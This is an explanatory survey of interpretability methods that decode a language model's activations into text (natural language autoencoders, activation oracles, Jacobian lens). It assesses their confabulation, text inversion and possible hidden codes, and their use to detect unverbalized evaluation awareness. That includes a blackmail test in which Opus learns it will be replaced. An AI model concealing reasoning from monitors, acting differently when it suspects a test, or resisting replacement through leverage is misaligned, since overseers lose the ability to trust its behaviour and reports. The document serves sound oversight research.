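In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and decoded the activation at the line break that followed. The decoded text described playful verse and repeatedly gave "rabbit" as the likely end of the next line, and Opus did end the couplet with that word. The decoded text also mentioned a heading and other lines of verse that weren't in the prompt. Such confabulations are common, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA output for recurring themes instead of individual details.

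#### What the training does not require

The loss rewards a description only for leading the reconstructor to the right activation, so the description doesn't have to be true or even readable. A private code shared by the two models would work. A word-for-word copy of the original text would also work, because the reconstructor consists of the target's early layers and would compute much the same activation from the same words.

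Both tendencies have appeared to some extent. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Finished NLAs sometimes quote the original text, although their 500-token limit prevents them from copying a long text in full. The warm start and a penalty for moving too far from a reference model's choice of words both help keep the output readable. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the finished NLAs probably don't depend on a hidden code.

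Training does less to keep the explanations true, since it may not penalize a false claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner trained NLAs that differed only in the explanations used for the warm start. When the warm start used plausible explanations, the share of the NLA's own explanations that were plausible fell from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during reinforcement learning. With implausible ones, the share rose from 0.08 to 0.7 percent. The experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, but it suggests that plausible explanations come much more from the warm start than from the reconstruction objective.

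Chalnev independently developed a very similar system, cycle-consistent activation oracles, with the same two stages of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of it while writing their paper. The fact that two groups arrived at the same design is some evidence that the method works outside one laboratory's models, though it doesn't make the descriptions more accurate.

#### Later changes to the design

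A high FVE doesn't guarantee useful descriptions, since the facts an auditor needs may account for very little of the variation among activations. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked scores on several tests through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B. All the scores rose sharply over the first 100 rounds, but some then got worse even though reconstruction kept improving. One that got worse measured whether the description named a plausible technique for a maths problem that the model had to answer without writing any reasoning. They say longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information more useful for reconstruction.

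They also changed what the verbalizer receives, because the choice of layer affects what it can report. For six of the secret words in the Taboo task, an ordinary NLA named the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. Their improved version receives activations from 28 layers at once, plus a weighted summary of the activations at all earlier positions. The reconstruction target is still the single original layer, because adding layers to it brought no benefit.

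To reduce false claims, another language model also checks the description against the text during the last 50 rounds of training and adjusts the reward for claims that are verifiably true or false. This substantially improved the accuracy of checkable claims. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims about the text, not about the model's internal state.

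Developers don't need to train a new NLA for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that an NLA can be used on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target with little loss of FVE. Training a verbalizer for each version would cost more than the audit itself, according to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*.

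### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, returns to translating activations into lists of tokens. It improves on the logit lens by estimating how the skipped layers would have changed the activation.

Suppose someone slightly increases one of the numbers in an activation halfway through the model. Every number in the final layer shifts a little in response, both at the same token position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these sensitivities, with one column for each number in the activation and one row for each number in the final layer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, write the version used by the J-lens as:

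$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \geq t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The sum covers the current position and all later ones, and the average is over many positions in a large collection of ordinary text. Each layer gets one such matrix. Gong and colleagues write an average over later positions instead of the sum. This mainly changes the scale of the matrix, and the rescaling in the next step removes that difference.

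To read a new activation, the lens multiplies it by the matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_{\ell,t}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t})\right)$$

This is the logit lens formula with one added matrix, $J_\ell$. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) points out that the two methods give the same result if $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged.

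The J-lens sums over later positions, so a token can rank high because the activation makes the model more likely to use it several words later. Because the lens also averages over texts, it shows what an activation of this kind usually disposes the model to say, which may differ from its effect in the transcript under examination. It is also a linear approximation to nonlinear layers, so it can miss effects that depend on several things being present together.

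Fitting the J-lens uses no labels, example descriptions or second language model. *U-Space* (2026) describes running unlabelled prompts through the frozen model and calculating the derivatives backwards from the final layers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) contrasts this with the tuned lens, which learns its correction by supervised training. Without a second language model, the J-lens can't make up a sentence as a verbalizer can. Its errors come from the approximation or from a person reading too much into the list.

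#### Lists of tokens compared with prose

A list of tokens doesn't show how the words are related. In the piano tuner example, an NLA might produce a sentence saying that the user has suggested B. The J-lens might rank "user", "suggest" and "B" near the top. That list would also fit a model that had considered the suggestion and rejected it, so the auditor has to infer the relationship between the words.

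The lens also scores one token at a time, so it splits up any idea that takes several tokens to write. Gong and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-8B for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent the concept of a black hole first. The J-lens ranked "black" eighth at layer 24, but that token alone could equally be part of "black coffee".

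Concept Lens, a method published in August 2026, tries to recover whole phrases. It takes high-ranking tokens from the J-lens and prompts the model to complete them into phrases, using the original prompt as a guide. It then puts each phrase into a fixed, unrelated prompt, saves the resulting activations, and measures how well they match the activation being examined. The best matches go into a ranked list alongside the single tokens.

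The method was tested on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank sentences, each of which required an unstated intermediate idea. The correct phrase reached the top ten 36.6 percent of the time on average across five models. Replacing the J-lens with another token-level lens, the R-lens, raised the figure to 54.5 percent. An earlier method that chooses from a predefined list of concepts scored 21.7 percent. Finding candidates was the main difficulty. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80 percent of cases for every model.

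Concept Lens can also distinguish between two runs that end in the same answer. In one demonstration, a model read a consistent version and a self-contradictory version of a puzzle about people's ages, and answered both times that Noor was the youngest. The lens showed the idea of the youngest person for the consistent version and a contradiction between the statements for the other. But the original prompt guides the search for candidate phrases, so a phrase may become a candidate because the prompt suggested it. The separate matching step reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

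Lists of tokens are easy to process in bulk. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) sorts relevant tokens into groups and adds up each group's probability at a given position, averaging over layers 24 to 58. Researchers can then compare these numbers across transcripts instead of judging individual words. However, they have to decide in advance which words matter, so the method loses some of the openness that makes the J-lens useful for exploration.

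### What each method allows an auditor to do

The methods suit different parts of a comparison with a chain of thought:

| | Patchscopes and SelfIE | Activation oracle | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor asks a question | Yes, or gives a prompt to complete | Yes | No | No |
| Activations per reading | Usually one | One or many | One in the original design | One |
| Output | Free text | An answer, from one word to a few sentences | Several short paragraphs | Ranked tokens |
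| Preparation | None | Fine-tuning one model | Warm start, then joint training of two models | Averaging derivatives over ordinary text |
| Cost of a reading | A short generation | A short generation | About 500 generated tokens | A few matrix multiplications |

#### Open and prompted output

An auditor can ask an oracle directly about a suspicion. If a chain of thought about piano tuners ends at the option the user favoured, the auditor can ask the oracle whether the model is taking the user's opinion into account. An NLA might describe the household figures and the style of the text without mentioning the user, which would leave the question open.

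The disadvantage is that the question suggests an answer, and an oracle, as a capable language model, can guess what a user might have said. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to content that appears unprompted. In one of their cases, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, when nobody would have thought to ask about it. The researchers also trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording a question moved the scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

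These strengths can be combined in one model. The same researchers fine-tuned NLA verbalizers on LatentQA data, which produced working oracles that did better than a model with no earlier training on activations. Oracles that started from context prediction were often about as good and cost less to train, so an NLA is an expensive starting point for someone who only wants to ask questions.

#### One activation or many

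A reasoning step usually covers many tokens, which favours methods that can read several activations together. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when the oracle received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text. However, 2.10 is still a low score, and the auditor can't tell which of the 50 activations the answer came from.

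In the original NLA design, each description corresponds to one token, and each J-lens list corresponds to one token and one layer. This makes it easier to tell where content appeared, but the auditor has to piece together many separate readings.

#### Access

All these methods need the model's activations, so an outside auditor who can only exchange messages with a closed model must rely on the developer to run the check. Oracles and NLAs also start from copies of the model's weights, and fitting a J-lens requires backpropagating through the model.

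Researchers have already done much of the preparation for open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues released trained oracles, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several popular models. Code and ready-made matrices for the J-lens are also public. *REVEAL* (2026), which studies traces from AI agents, used these matrices without fitting any of its own. With their Universal Activation Verbalizer (2026), Zhao and colleagues try to avoid training a whole new translator for each model.

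#### Cost

Training an oracle takes fairly little computation. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and about 90 processor hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor hours, and raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

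The compute needed to decode activations matters more for long transcripts. An NLA generates about 500 tokens per activation, so decoding every position in a 10,000-token chain of thought would produce 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider 10,000 tokens roughly the practical limit for a transcript, and agents' transcripts are often much longer.

The J-lens takes far less computation than an NLA. In a model with 8 billion parameters, generating one token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications, and an NLA description takes about 4 trillion. If activations have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, one J-lens reading takes about 630 million multiplications, less than a tenth of the number needed to generate a single token. An auditor could apply the J-lens to every layer at every position and still use much less computation than generating one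 NLA description per position would take.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the computation NLAs need by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. How well this works depends on how widely the content is spread. When Qwen3-8B made up a fact because a tool was broken, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging made them easier to find until the stretch grew longer than the passage. In the Taboo task, the secret word appeared mostly at the start of the model's reply, and the NLA named it less often as the stretch grew. An auditor looking for the user's suggestion in the piano tuner example wouldn't know in advance which case applied.

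## Whether the decoded text comes from the activation

In the piano tuner example, the text decoded at "one in eight" reads "the user has suggested B". An auditor can use that sentence as evidence against the chain of thought only if it reports something the activation encodes. Experiments so far suggest that translators extract real information from activations, but much of it is about the visible text, and most of the specific details in NLA descriptions are false.

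### Confabulation, text inversion and borrowed knowledge

A translator confabulates when it makes a claim that has no basis in the activation or is false about the model's input. When decoding the activation at "one in eight", for example, it might write that the user teaches the piano, though the user never said so. An auditor can catch that error by rereading the prompt, but rereading won't expose a confabulated claim about the model itself, such as "the model doubts this estimate".

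In text inversion, the translator only paraphrases the words near an activation. The paraphrase may be true, but the auditor can already read those words in the transcript.

A translator can also answer from its own knowledge. It is a language model, so once it recognizes a question about piano tuners, it may supply a typical tuning frequency from memory. This is hard to detect when the translator started as a copy of the target model, because the two share most of their knowledge.

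Text inversion does particular damage here, because the words nearest to the activations an auditor wants to read are usually the chain of thought. A translator that paraphrases them will agree with the written reasoning whether or not it is faithful. If $F$ means that the reasoning is faithful, $U$ that it is unfaithful and $A$ that the decoded text agrees with it, then:

$$\frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(U \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(A \mid U)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(U)}$$

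If the translator only paraphrases, agreement is equally likely in both cases, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from the agreement.

Inversion can also cause false alarms, as when a translator recovers the user's suggestion from the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles first to reproduce the tokens before an activation (inversion) and then to answer questions. On a test about hints and chains of thought, the oracles with the most inversion training tried to reproduce the preceding tokens instead of answering the question.

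### Tests for privileged information

An auditor wants privileged information, meaning information in the activation that nobody could infer from the model's visible input and output. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined whether a benchmark from earlier work required such information. They tested Patchscopes and a translator fine-tuned on LatentQA, using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Ministral. The benchmark's questions are about simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the input.

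A control experiment gave the same model the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama, the control averaged 64 percent over six kinds of fact, the same as the LatentQA translator, while Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. With Ministral, the control scored 68 percent, against 61 and 27 percent for the two translators. A good score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what the target model was doing internally.

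The NLA evaluations have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track how informative the descriptions became. They use the tests only to compare one NLA with another.

Li and colleagues also showed that text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. An ordinary language model answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This procedure also averaged 64 percent when it used all the activations from one layer. With a single activation, the reconstructions were much poorer, but the procedure still matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks. The translators may not work this way, but their scores don't rule it out.

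To separate the target's knowledge from the translator's, the researchers made up people and taught facts about them to the target alone. Each person had a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. In one dataset the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the person's name, in another the researchers shuffled them, and in a third both the names and the facts were pure fantasy. These are the shares of correct answers about the country of origin:

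| Facts taught to the target | Text only, no activations | Patchscopes | LatentQA translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA translator did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. When the activations came from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the translators' answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those facts. On the fantasy data, every method scored zero on all six attributes.

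A score of zero could mean that the translator can't express a fact it wasn't trained on, or that the activation doesn't hold the fact in readable form. The follow-up only partly settles which. After the researchers trained the translator on the fantasy facts too, the LatentQA version scored 15 to 33 percent. But a probe trained directly on the activations scored only 18 to 38 percent, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read.

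In the more telling reverse test, the translator had learned the fantasy facts and the target hadn't, so a faithful translation should have scored zero. The LatentQA translator scored between 12 and 45 percent. Lucky guesses probably explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but they don't easily explain the higher scores.

Both translators come from 2024 methods, and the models are small. Later work has used tests closer to those Li and colleagues ask for. Karvonen and colleagues chose evaluation tasks whose answers do not appear in the input text, such as the secret words in the Taboo task. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* describes decoding the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the model it was made from. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what the text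 contributes. The NLAs still recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

That is good evidence that an NLA can convey privileged information. The evidence would be stronger with a control that guesses the word from the conversation alone, because a Taboo model's hints may be enough for any attentive reader to work out the word.

### How often NLA descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and checked each one against the text. Claims about themes were supported much more often than claims about specifics. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but it also referred to a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

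*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the text supported 64 percent of this NLA's claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named entities and 24 percent of those about details. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

The researchers decoded the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. However, neighbouring activations come from almost the same text, so a translator can repeat a mistake. Text inversion would also produce claims that are repeated and true.

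Another test used the reconstructor to check individual claims in the decoded text. If a claim doesn't reflect the activation, deleting it should increase the reconstruction error only slightly. Deleting true claims did increase the error more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were too noisy for an auditor to rely on.

False claims can still carry information. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B that produced names, numbers and quotations of which about 90 percent had no support in the text. Replacing these specifics with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor was evidently using details that were mostly wrong. For example, a wrong name may indicate that the text contains a man's name at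 a certain point.

This doesn't contradict the deletion test, which compared true claims with false ones rather than specifics with themes. It may also help explain why training doesn't remove confabulation. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while reconstruction improved.

The same researchers looked for steganography, meaning information hidden in the wording of a description instead of its ordinary meaning. They paraphrased the descriptions, translated them and shuffled the order of their points, and each change had little effect on the FVE. The effect would have grown during training if the two models were gradually developing a code, but it didn't. Removing contradictions or cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially. The researchers attributed this to lost content, which is reasonable,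 though it means some of the useful content was in statements that contradicted each other.

All these error rates are for claims about the input, because the judge could check only those. An auditor comparing decoded text with a chain of thought usually cares more about claims such as "the model has already decided on B". The preference for themes and repeated claims may carry over to such claims, but this analysis doesn't test that. An auditor also can't solve the problem by keeping only the claims that the transcript confirms, since text inversion could have produced all of them.

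Other interpretability methods offer a partial check on the NLA's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions strongly agreed with features from sparse autoencoders, which have less capacity to make things up. But the features are usually broader than the NLA's claims, so they may support a claim's theme but not its details.

### What the warm start contributes

The warm start is another possible source of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their prompt for Claude's summaries deliberately "leads the witness" by asking what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a text. They wanted summaries similar to the descriptions the NLA would later write. An NLA may describe a model's expectations and concerns because Claude's summaries did so.

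They tried to limit the bias by using mostly ordinary text, which has no assistant for Claude to speculate about, instead of conversations, but they did not study the effect closely. Šekrst and Geld see the same fault here as in a chain of thought. In both cases, people treat words that a model learned to produce alongside a process as a report on that process.

Zhang and Turner's warm-start experiment tests how much of Claude's contribution survives reinforcement learning. In one version, they ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 rounds, about 12 percent of the training. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the text of the summaries. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9 percent within 100 rounds and 0.6 percent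 within 200.

Training easily removes content that is the same for every text, because it takes up space in a description limited to 150 tokens without helping reconstruction. False content that varies with the text is much harder to remove. When Claude wrote summaries that were related to the text but false, almost all of the claims made by the NLA trained on them were still implausible at the end of training, even though its FVE of 0.68 was close to the 0.70 of the NLA trained on normal summaries.

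*How robust are natural language autoencoders* suggests an explanation for the high FVE. Even when Claude was told to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which is about that word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. So the score can depend heavily on a word that the auditor can already see.

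Zhang and Turner saw plausible claims become rarer during reinforcement learning, even with normal summaries. That may not happen in NLAs for larger models, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, and Zhang and Turner used only a fifth of the standard training data. But the Carthage results shouldn't reassure an auditor much, because a bias that varies with the text could survive training. For example, Claude might tend to say that a model was "influenced by the user" whenever the text contained an opinion.

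### Maths solved without written reasoning

When a model answers without writing any reasoning, there is no chain of thought for the translator to paraphrase. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, a June 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, uses such answers to test the publicly available NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer about 900 easy competition problems immediately. The researchers decoded the activation at the last position before the answer and had Claude Opus 4.7 grade the description.

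The Qwen NLA was almost useless. These are the results for Gemma and Llama on the 123 easiest problems, of which each model got 45 right and 78 wrong:

| The description… | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| at least hints at steps towards it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
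| resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description gave the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2, along with a few wrong numbers. Other descriptions matched the theme of the problem but got the details wrong. In one problem, Gemma had to work out how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar would buy. The description mentioned dividing a dollar by 25 cents and gave both 4 and 41 as answers.

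The decoded text may lack Gemma's answer even if it describes the activation perfectly, because Gemma may often not have settled on an answer by the layer the NLA reads. At the last layer, a probe predicted the first token of the answer about 80 percent of the time, but at the NLA's layer it did no better than always guessing "1". The researchers had little data for the probe and call the result tentative.

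#### Comparison with an average vector

The researchers also tested whether the NLAs were accurate enough to capture the details of a problem. They wrote versions of the soup problem with different prices and compared two estimates of each activation. One was the NLA's reconstruction. The other was the average activation over all the versions, which contains no information about any particular price. The average was closer to the actual activation for all three NLAs.

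This is compatible with a high overall FVE. In the earlier worked example, guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA an error of 0.15, for an FVE of 0.70. Ordinary texts differ a great deal, so guessing the average does badly. If versions of one problem differ from their own average by only 0.05, the same NLA error gives:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.05} = -2$$

An NLA whose reconstructions are less accurate than the average vector can still capture some information about the price. Gemma's reconstructions clearly responded to changes in price, Llama's only slightly, and Qwen's apparently not at all. But the error was larger than the differences an auditor would want to see. The difference between a model estimating one piano in eight households and one in twenty could be among them.

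#### Invented descriptions

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent NLA-style descriptions from the problem statements, without access to any activation, and fed them to the reconstructor. The reconstructor reconstructed the activation as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real description, though it usually did worse with a single invented one.

The comparison slightly favors the invented descriptions, because picking the best of ten requires the real activation. The result shows that the reconstruction score can't distinguish a description of the model's calculation from a plausible story about the same problem, but this doesn't mean the verbalizer ignored its input. Sonnet could also read the problem, while the verbalizer had only one activation to work from.

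A translator could produce most of the results in the table by recovering the problem and the likely answer and then inventing steps between them. Steps towards a correct answer are easier to invent, which fits the large gap between right and wrong answers. But the gap may instead arise because models guess when a problem is too hard.

One apparent success may not show that the description came from the activation. Gemma had to find the smallest $n$ for which $2^n + 1$ and $2^n - 1$ are both composite, and answered 561 instead of 6. The description referred to pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. But Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed this mistake without the description, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten descriptions it invented from the problem and the wrong answer.

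The researchers found a clearer case of invented text in an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B. Given the activations from the problem text, the oracle wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer, even for problems Qwen3-8B had got badly wrong. Without those activations, it sometimes solved a different problem. For example, Qwen3-8B had correctly worked out that there are 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, but the oracle explained the answer as the number of ways to sort eight people into couples. The mathematics is the same, so the oracle had probably picked up some real information from the activations and made up the rest.

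### Controls and repairs

The most direct response is to improve reconstruction. If an NLA reconstructed activations from versions of a single problem more accurately than the average vector does, its descriptions would have to convey something about how those versions differ. Paraphrasing the descriptions could then rule out a hidden code. The researchers who ran the maths evaluation suspect that current open-weight NLAs are too inaccurate, and would like to see the test repeated on NLAs for the most capable models.

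A higher FVE on ordinary text is a poor substitute for that test. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more plausible claims than the small Qwen NLA, despite a lower FVE (0.61 versus 0.70). In *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.185 to 0.413, but language-model judges preferred the resulting descriptions only 54.5 percent of the time.

The same post describes adding a fact-checking reward, equal to the share of names, numbers and similar details in a description that also occur in the source text. Over 800 further training steps, this share rose from 0.124 to 0.417 while the FVE hardly changed, and the judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6 percent of the time. The work covers one model and has not been peer reviewed, but the result is consistent with the improvement Bazzani and Mossing got from a similar reward. The result shows that much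 of the confabulation is avoidable. However, the verbalizer can increase the reward by repeating details from the text, so the training may replace confabulation with text inversion.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* proposes using one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation and a separate model, with no further training, to answer questions about the reconstruction. An auditor can read the reconstructed text to see what the answer relied on. The method recovered general meaning better than the best alternative by up to 17.1 percentage points, and details by up to 9.3. It suits someone who wants to know what an activation retains of its input. But if the input is an unfaithful chain of thought, a more accurate reconstruction will contain the same unfaithful reasoning.

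Artificial texts allow a stricter test of individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation can contain. Some details are still present at the chosen position, some have faded, and others appear only later in the text. A claim about a detail the model hasn't read yet must be a guess, even if it is correct.

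An auditor who already has a particular property in mind can also check the decoded text with probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports Chalnev's finding that linear probes classified activations more accurately than his decoder did, so the activations contained information that the decoder failed to put into words.

For an ordinary transcript, the most useful control is to run the translator's task without the activation. The auditor gives another model the text up to the chosen token, asks it to write what the translator would, and repeats this several times. Content that also appears in these guesses is weak evidence about the audited model's internal state.

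This control will also discard some accurate readings. A model's weights and the text it has read determine its activations, so a capable enough reader could in principle infer much of what they contain. For example, the decoded text may be right about Gemma and Carmichael numbers even though Opus could guess the same thing.

In the piano tuner example, "the user has suggested B" would almost certainly fail the control, because that sentence is in the prompt. A better candidate would be an estimate that appears repeatedly in the decoded text but nowhere in the transcript, such as one piano in twenty households, provided that guesses made without the activation rarely included it.

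## Information and intentions absent from the written reasoning

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can show up in its activations without appearing anywhere in the transcript. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write it down, and when they don't, researchers call it unverbalized evaluation awareness. Safety tests put models in invented situations, and researchers learn little from good behaviour there if the model behaves well because it has recognized the test.

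In one such test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to replace it and that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus declined to blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the decoded text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The translator might have added that remark, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such readings occur and whether they become more or less common when they should.

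### Measuring suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from Opus's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls, and decoded the activation at each one into a description. A language model graded each description separately. If any of the 50 referred to an evaluation, the researchers counted the whole transcript as showing awareness of being evaluated. Another grader checked whether Opus had said in its own text that it suspected an evaluation.

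The first grader had to separate descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe exam-like material. It counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", since GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, but not a remark about the format of Indian chemistry exams. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent, so it evidently applied the criterion as intended. But the criterion is broad, because a model can recognize the style of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested.

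#### Tests compared with ordinary use

The researchers applied this to seven alignment evaluations, nine capability evaluations, and transcripts from ordinary use. Among 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they flagged the two conversations about designing evaluations mentioned earlier, a rate they took as an approximate noise floor. Decoded awareness exceeded 5 percent on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Opus expressed no suspicion in writing. Written suspicion exceeded 5 percent only in the blackmail scenario, where much of it did not appear in the decoded text.

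Anthropic gives some of the individual rates. The decoded text showed awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding and on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was under 1 percent in conversations from claude.ai.

Two flagged transcripts out of 50 give only a rough estimate of the noise, since the true rate for such transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation just above 5 percent therefore isn't clearly different from ordinary coding. The higher rates are more convincing. The researchers also included conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. These resemble alignment tests in subject matter, but their rate of decoded awareness was also low.

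#### Steering

For the second manipulation, the researchers changed Opus's activations instead of its prompts. They recorded its activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They added or subtracted the difference between the two at every layer while Opus responded. The added vector was about a tenth as long as a typical activation in the middle layer.

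On all six evaluations tested, adding the vector raised decoded awareness and subtracting it lowered it, even on GPQA and MMLU, another question-answering benchmark, where Opus wrote nothing about being tested. The researchers also went back to transcripts from Opus's pre-release audit, which covered nine alignment evaluations. Opus showed almost no awareness on six of these to begin with. On the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both decoded and written suspicion.

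The increase is weaker evidence than the decrease. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may simply have described what they had added. The decrease suggests that readings from unmodified activations depended on the same direction. But that direction may represent more than testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model from June 2026, cites a finding by Aranguri and Bloom that a similar vector may also affect how conversational and friendly a model is.

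#### More realistic prompts

For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts from 11 evaluations to look less like tests and more like ordinary requests. One GPQA question gave measurements of an unknown compound and four options. It became a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory and wanted to know which one it was. The researchers spot-checked that the tasks were still the same.

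Decoded awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise. A translator that only paraphrased the exam format would produce the same pattern, and would also separate tests from ordinary use. Paraphrasing explains the steering result less well, because the prompts did not change. Each manipulation has a different weakness, so consistent results across them are better evidence than any one result alone.

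#### Why the rates are only relative

All three predictions concern the direction of a change. If $c$ is the probability Opus assigns to being in a test and $f(c)$ is the share of transcripts flagged, the manipulations are evidence that $f$ rises with $c$, but many different curves would fit that evidence. A flag rate of 20 percent could go with a $c$ of 5 percent or of 90 percent, and to find out which, the researchers would need transcripts for which they already knew $c$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that their rates are calibrated, and they call the rule of flagging a transcript for any one of 50 tokens arbitrary.

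The number of sampled tokens alone can change the rate enormously. If each token has an independent chance $q$ of yielding a description that mentions a test, the chance of flagging a transcript after $n$ tokens is:

$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If $q$ is 0.3 percent, sampling 50 tokens would flag 14 percent of transcripts and sampling 300 would flag 59 percent, even if the model suspects the same things in both cases. Real tokens aren't independent, but the percentage flagged still depends on $n$. For Mythos 5, Anthropic switched to reporting the percentage of 300 sampled tokens that showed awareness, which avoids this problem.

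Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare either conditions or evaluations. Comparing one evaluation under two conditions is safer. Responses to different evaluations vary in length and in how the relevant passages are spread through them, so the same degree of suspicion can produce different rates.

### Decoding compared with asking

An auditor could also append a question asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer decoding activations.

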